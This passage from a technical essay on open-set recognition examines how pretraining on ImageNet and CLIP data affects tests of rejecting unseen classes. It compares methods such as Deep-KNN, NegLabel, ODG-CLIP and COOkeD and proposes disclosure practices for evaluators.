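The open-world extensions ensure that no fine-tuning image is labelled with a new class, though the class may still appear in images labelled as something else. They don't ensure that the model never saw the class in pretraining. Holding out some of a benchmark's own classes doesn't solve this, because it changes only the fine-tuning.

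### Which added classes does ImageNet-1K contain?

DomainBed's standard network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's photos and labels (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, 2024). The table compares ImageNet-1K's labels with the 19 classes that Müller and colleagues added to the four benchmarks.

| Match in ImageNet-1K | Added classes |
|---|---|
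| class with the same name | ambulance, backpack, baseball, basketball |
| one or more narrower classes | apple (Granny Smith), bear (brown bear), bed (four-poster), bicycle (mountain bike), bread (French loaf), butterfly (monarch), cat (tabby), elephant (African elephant), guitar (electric guitar), horse (sorrel) |
| similar object only | alarm clock (digital clock) |
| none | bat, cake, carrot, giraffe |

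By this count, ImageNet-1K covers 14 of the 19 classes: eight of the ten added to PACS, three of the five added to OfficeHome, and two of the three added to VLCS and to TerraIncognita. These matches are by name and rely on general familiarity with ImageNet-1K's labels, so exact counts would need checking against the official list. An object without its own label may still appear in the images, such as a giraffe behind a zebra or a carrot on a plate.

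### How exposure can help a rejection score

To distinguish an African elephant from a sorrel horse, a network needs features that differ between them, such as one that responds to a trunk. Fine-tuning on VLCS, which has no elephants, creates little pressure to keep or remove that feature.

Suppose three features respond to legs, ears and a trunk. A training photo of a dog has the values (3, 4, 0) and a test photo of an elephant has (3, 4, 5). The Deep-KNN distance between the two photos is 0.77. If fine-tuning weakens the trunk feature from 5 to 1, the distance falls to 0.20. If the network never learned the feature, the distance is zero and Deep-KNN can't detect the elephant.

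The last case resembles the CIFAR-10 experiment by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, in which a network trained on cats, but not on dogs, barely separated the two. Pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds, would have taught the network features that distinguish them. Scores based on logits should benefit less from pretraining than the feature-based scores, Deep-KNN and ViM, because the last layer may ignore features that don't help with the known classes. Pretraining may therefore explain part of the lead that Deep-KNN and ViM had in the extended tests.

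PACS allows a rough check because it includes both elephants and giraffes, and ImageNet-1K has labels only for elephants. If a score rejected far more elephants than giraffes, that would suggest a benefit from pretraining, but the evidence would be weak because the two animals differ in many other ways. A better test would repeat the experiment with a network whose pretraining data contained no elephants.

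### Does pretraining leak information about the test?

Yu and colleagues studied the same problem for known classes. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the source domains in two ways. One updated only the last layer and left the pretrained features unchanged. The other updated the whole network, which should work better if the network learns something useful about the target from the source domains. The table gives accuracy on the target domains.

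| Target | Only the last layer trained | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photo | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, art painting | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoon | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketch | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| VLCS, average | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| OfficeHome, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| TerraIncognita, average | 37.6% | 48.1% |

On PACS photos, VLCS and OfficeHome, training the whole network helped little or not at all. Yu and colleagues conclude that accuracy there comes mostly from pretraining, and they call this a leak of test information. They also measured how much each domain differs from ImageNet, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images. For PACS, the distance rises from 104 for photos to 128 for paintings, 149 for cartoons and 210 for sketches. Training the whole network helps more in the same order.

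Yu and colleagues also mention another explanation for these results, that fine-tuning can distort features that were already good enough for the target. Even then, the good features came from pretraining. "Leak" is a strong word for this, since no one has shown that the pretraining data contained the test images themselves. But the experiment does show that a high score on PACS photos is little evidence of what a classifier learned from paintings, cartoons and sketches.

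Yu and colleagues recommend self-supervised pretraining as a remedy, which uses images without labels. With MoCo-v2, one such method, accuracy on OfficeHome rose from 43.4% when they trained only the last layer to 57.3% when they trained the whole network. Fine-tuning was useful again, but accuracy was 8.2 points lower than with ordinary pretraining.

The change also reordered ten domain generalization algorithms. RSC moved from seventh place to second and Fishr from third to eighth, while SWAD stayed first. Some of these moves mean little, because fourth and tenth place were only 1.4 points apart in the new ranking. The comparison with networks trained from scratch is more informative, though training from scratch is practical only on larger data sets such as DomainNet. The ranking from scratch had a correlation of 0.26 with the ranking under ordinary pretraining and 0.58 with the ranking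 under MoCo-v2.

Yu and colleagues didn't test rejection, and their remedy, self-supervised pretraining, only partly solves the problem for unseen classes. It removes the label "African elephant", but the network still learns from the pictures of elephants.

### Rejecting images with a list of names

The problem is greater with CLIP, because its training images and captions come from across the web and cover far more than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CLIP also changes how a classifier can reject images, because it can compare an image with any class name. The known classes are then a list of names, and the classifier can reject an image that matches none of them well.

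Humblot-Renaux and colleagues describe the usual calculation. For each known class, the system uses a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", computes its similarity to the image, multiplies the result by 100 and applies softmax. Suppose a picture of an elephant has a similarity of 0.22 to "dog", 0.21 to "bird" and 0.17 to each of the other three VLCS classes. "Dog" then gets 72%, which may or may not be low enough to reject the picture. If the designer adds "elephant" to the classes and its similarity is 0.28, the share for "dog" drops to 0.2%.

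Adding the unseen class's name solves the problem only because the designer knew which class to expect. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that knowing all the unseen classes in advance can count as an unfair advantage. The NegLabel method avoids this by adding the words from a large dictionary that are least similar to the known class names. If a picture matches those words better than the known names, the system rejects it.

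The extra words help on some images and hurt on others. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested NegLabel on unseen classes that resemble the known ones. With ImageNet-1K as the known classes, it reached an AUROC of 73.2%, against 68.9% for a score that used only the known class names. The extra words lowered the AUROC from 71.9% to 65.9% on satellite images and from 61.8% to 55.0% on textures.

In camera-trap tests by Noda and colleagues, NegLabel scored 78.7%, and using only the known class names scored 76.4%. CLIP's accuracy on the known animals was less than 15%, so it partly separated unseen classes from known ones while misidentifying most of the known animals. These scores may overstate how well it detects new species, because "empty" was one of the unseen classes, and telling an empty frame from one with an animal doesn't require recognizing a new species. Noda and colleagues also found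 that changes in appearance lowered the AUROC of all nine CLIP-based methods by about four to seven points on ImageNet-FS-X.

### Training an "unknown" answer on generated images

Instead of setting a threshold, a designer can add "unknown" to the list of answers. Singha, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *Unknown Prompt, the only Lacuna*, do this with a method called ODG-CLIP. It needs training images for the extra answer, and it gets them from the image generator Stable Diffusion:

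1. Ask for a picture in the style of a source domain, such as a sketch "of an unknown class".
2. Give the generator a negative prompt, a list of things to leave out, that contains the names of the known classes.
3. Discard pictures that are almost uniform.
4. Train on the remaining pictures, labelled "unknown", together with the source images.

ODG-CLIP leaves CLIP's two encoders unchanged and learns the prompts, which are lists of numbers that take the place of words such as "a photo of a". Each prompt includes information about the image's style. The method also adds information about each possible class to the image before encoding it. At test time, it chooses the answer that best matches the image, which can be a known class or "unknown".

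The table gives accuracy on known classes followed by the H-score. The tests follow the open domain generalization protocol. MaPLe also learns prompts.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 95.2% / 76.8% | 91.8% / 72.9% | 81.4% / 63.6% |
| MaPLe | 94.0% / 48.5% | 89.7% / 43.3% | 79.5% / 33.1% |
| MaPLe with the "unknown" answer | 91.5% / 82.6% | 91.7% / 72.7% | 85.0% / 80.6% |
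| ODG-CLIP | 99.5% / 99.7% | 95.7% / 86.5% | 98.3% / 96.1% |

Adding the "unknown" answer raised MaPLe's H-score by 29 to 48 points. Much of this gain may come from replacing a poor threshold, because MaPLe started far below plain CLIP. Ziyi Wang and colleagues tested MaPLe on OfficeHome with a different split of the classes, and it had an H-score of 76.6% without any generated images. MaPLe with the "unknown" answer was 17 points better than plain CLIP on OfficeHome and 6 points better on PACS, but no better on VLCS.

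The almost perfect result on PACS needs particular caution because the test class may not have been truly unseen. The classes are numbered alphabetically, and only the last is missing from the source domains, so the unseen class should be "person". Yet Singha, Jha and colleagues report in *Supplementary Materials* that Stable Diffusion kept drawing people and guitars when it had no negative prompt, and they describe both as known classes. If the negative prompt left out "person", the generator could have drawn people, and ODG-CLIP may have learned its "unknown" answer from the same class used to test it. If the negative prompt included "person", the method used the name of the unseen class during training.

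The results also have smaller problems. For PACS sketches, Singha and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.17% and an H-score of 99.67%. With that accuracy, the H-score can be at most 99.58%, even if the model rejects every image from an unseen class. The difference is tiny and may come from how they averaged the results. The comparison with MEDIC also looks uneven, because the scores listed for MEDIC on PACS and Digits-DG match those that Xiran Wang and colleagues published for an easier setting, in which every source domain has all the known classes.

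### Combining CLIP with a trained classifier

COOkeD, by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, needs no generated images. It averages the class probabilities of three classifiers: an ordinary one trained on the task, plain CLIP, and a single layer trained on CLIP's image features. The rejection score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which rises as they spread over more classes, including when the three classifiers confidently disagree.

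The next table shows results with ImageNet-1K as the known classes and NINCO as the unseen ones. All AUROC figures use the highest averaged probability as the score instead of the entropy. The "mixed" columns include both the ordinary test images and images of known classes with corruptions, new styles and other changes.

| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, mixed | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, mixed |
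|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.2% | 48.8% | 77.7% | 63.9% |
| Layer trained on CLIP's features | 74.6% | 61.9% | 76.9% | 60.4% |
| Plain CLIP | 67.0% | 59.2% | 75.1% | 66.2% |
| COOkeD | 77.3% | 64.7% | 82.2% | 68.1% |

COOkeD did best in every column, but its AUROC fell by 14 points when the test included changed images, while plain CLIP's fell by 9. COOkeD's two trained components seem to make it more sensitive to changes in appearance than plain CLIP is.

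Post-hoc scores on an ordinary classifier can still compete with methods that use CLIP. One comparison averaged AUROC over several sets of unseen classes, again with changed images of known classes. A score called SCALE reached 76.8% on a ResNet-50, and the best version of COOkeD, which used a larger CLIP model, reached 75.4%. But COOkeD classified 74.3% of the known images correctly, compared with 54.4% for the ResNet-50, and under the error-based aim this difference matters more than the small difference in AUROC. In the same comparison, ViM reached 66.3% and maximum softmax 66.6%, so ViM had no advantage over maximum softmax once the known classes also changed in appearance.

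Pretraining can also make a domain less new. Paintings and cartoons are common on the web, so CLIP's robustness to them may reflect familiarity. Satellite images appear to be less familiar. On a satellite set with 19 known classes, plain CLIP's accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 99.8% for a fine-tuned ResNet-18. Its AUROC for similar unseen classes was 72.5%, compared with 94.9% for the ResNet-18. COOkeD reached 94.3%, so adding CLIP lowered AUROC slightly instead of improving it.

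### Should pretraining count?

One view is that exposure in pretraining spoils a test of novelty. The test should show how a classifier reacts to something it hasn't learned, and a network with well-developed elephant features has already learned something about elephants. Exposure can also distort comparisons, because a method that merely preserves pretrained features may appear better at detecting new classes. Yu and colleagues make a similar argument about accuracy on known classes.

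The other view is that pretraining is part of the deployed system and belongs in the test. A biologist who wants a camera-trap classifier to reject elephants has no reason to care where the classifier learned its elephant features. Yu and colleagues accept this too, and recommend the strongest pretrained weights available if the goal is the best performance in use.

Both views are reasonable, but they support different claims. A test with a pretrained network can show that a system rejects classes missing from its label list. It can predict how the system will handle new classes in use only if those classes are about as familiar from pretraining as the ones in the test. This is plausible for elephants and guitars, which are common in photo collections, but much less so for a rare type of tumour or a newly designed machine part, where the test will probably overestimate how well the system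 performs.

An evaluator who wants to measure novelty should disclose:

- the pretraining data, and whether the network used its labels or only its images
- which unseen classes appear there, by name and, where possible, after a search of the images
- separate rejection rates for classes with and without a match
- results from a network without the exposure, if one is available.

A complete search of web-scale pretraining data may be impossible because the data are too large or not public. The evaluator can then claim only that the class is absent from the labels and the fine-tuning images.

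An evaluator who treats pretraining as part of the system should state which exact pretrained model was used and how it performs without fine-tuning, so that readers can see what the new method adds. The evaluator should also report the exact wording of every name and phrase given to the model, including negative words. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who used "vaulted or arched ceiling" for ImageNet's class "vault", warn that such changes noticeably affect CLIP's results. If the method trains on generated images, the evaluator should publish them or at least check them for the unseen classes, which for ODG-CLIP on PACS would mean counting the people in them.
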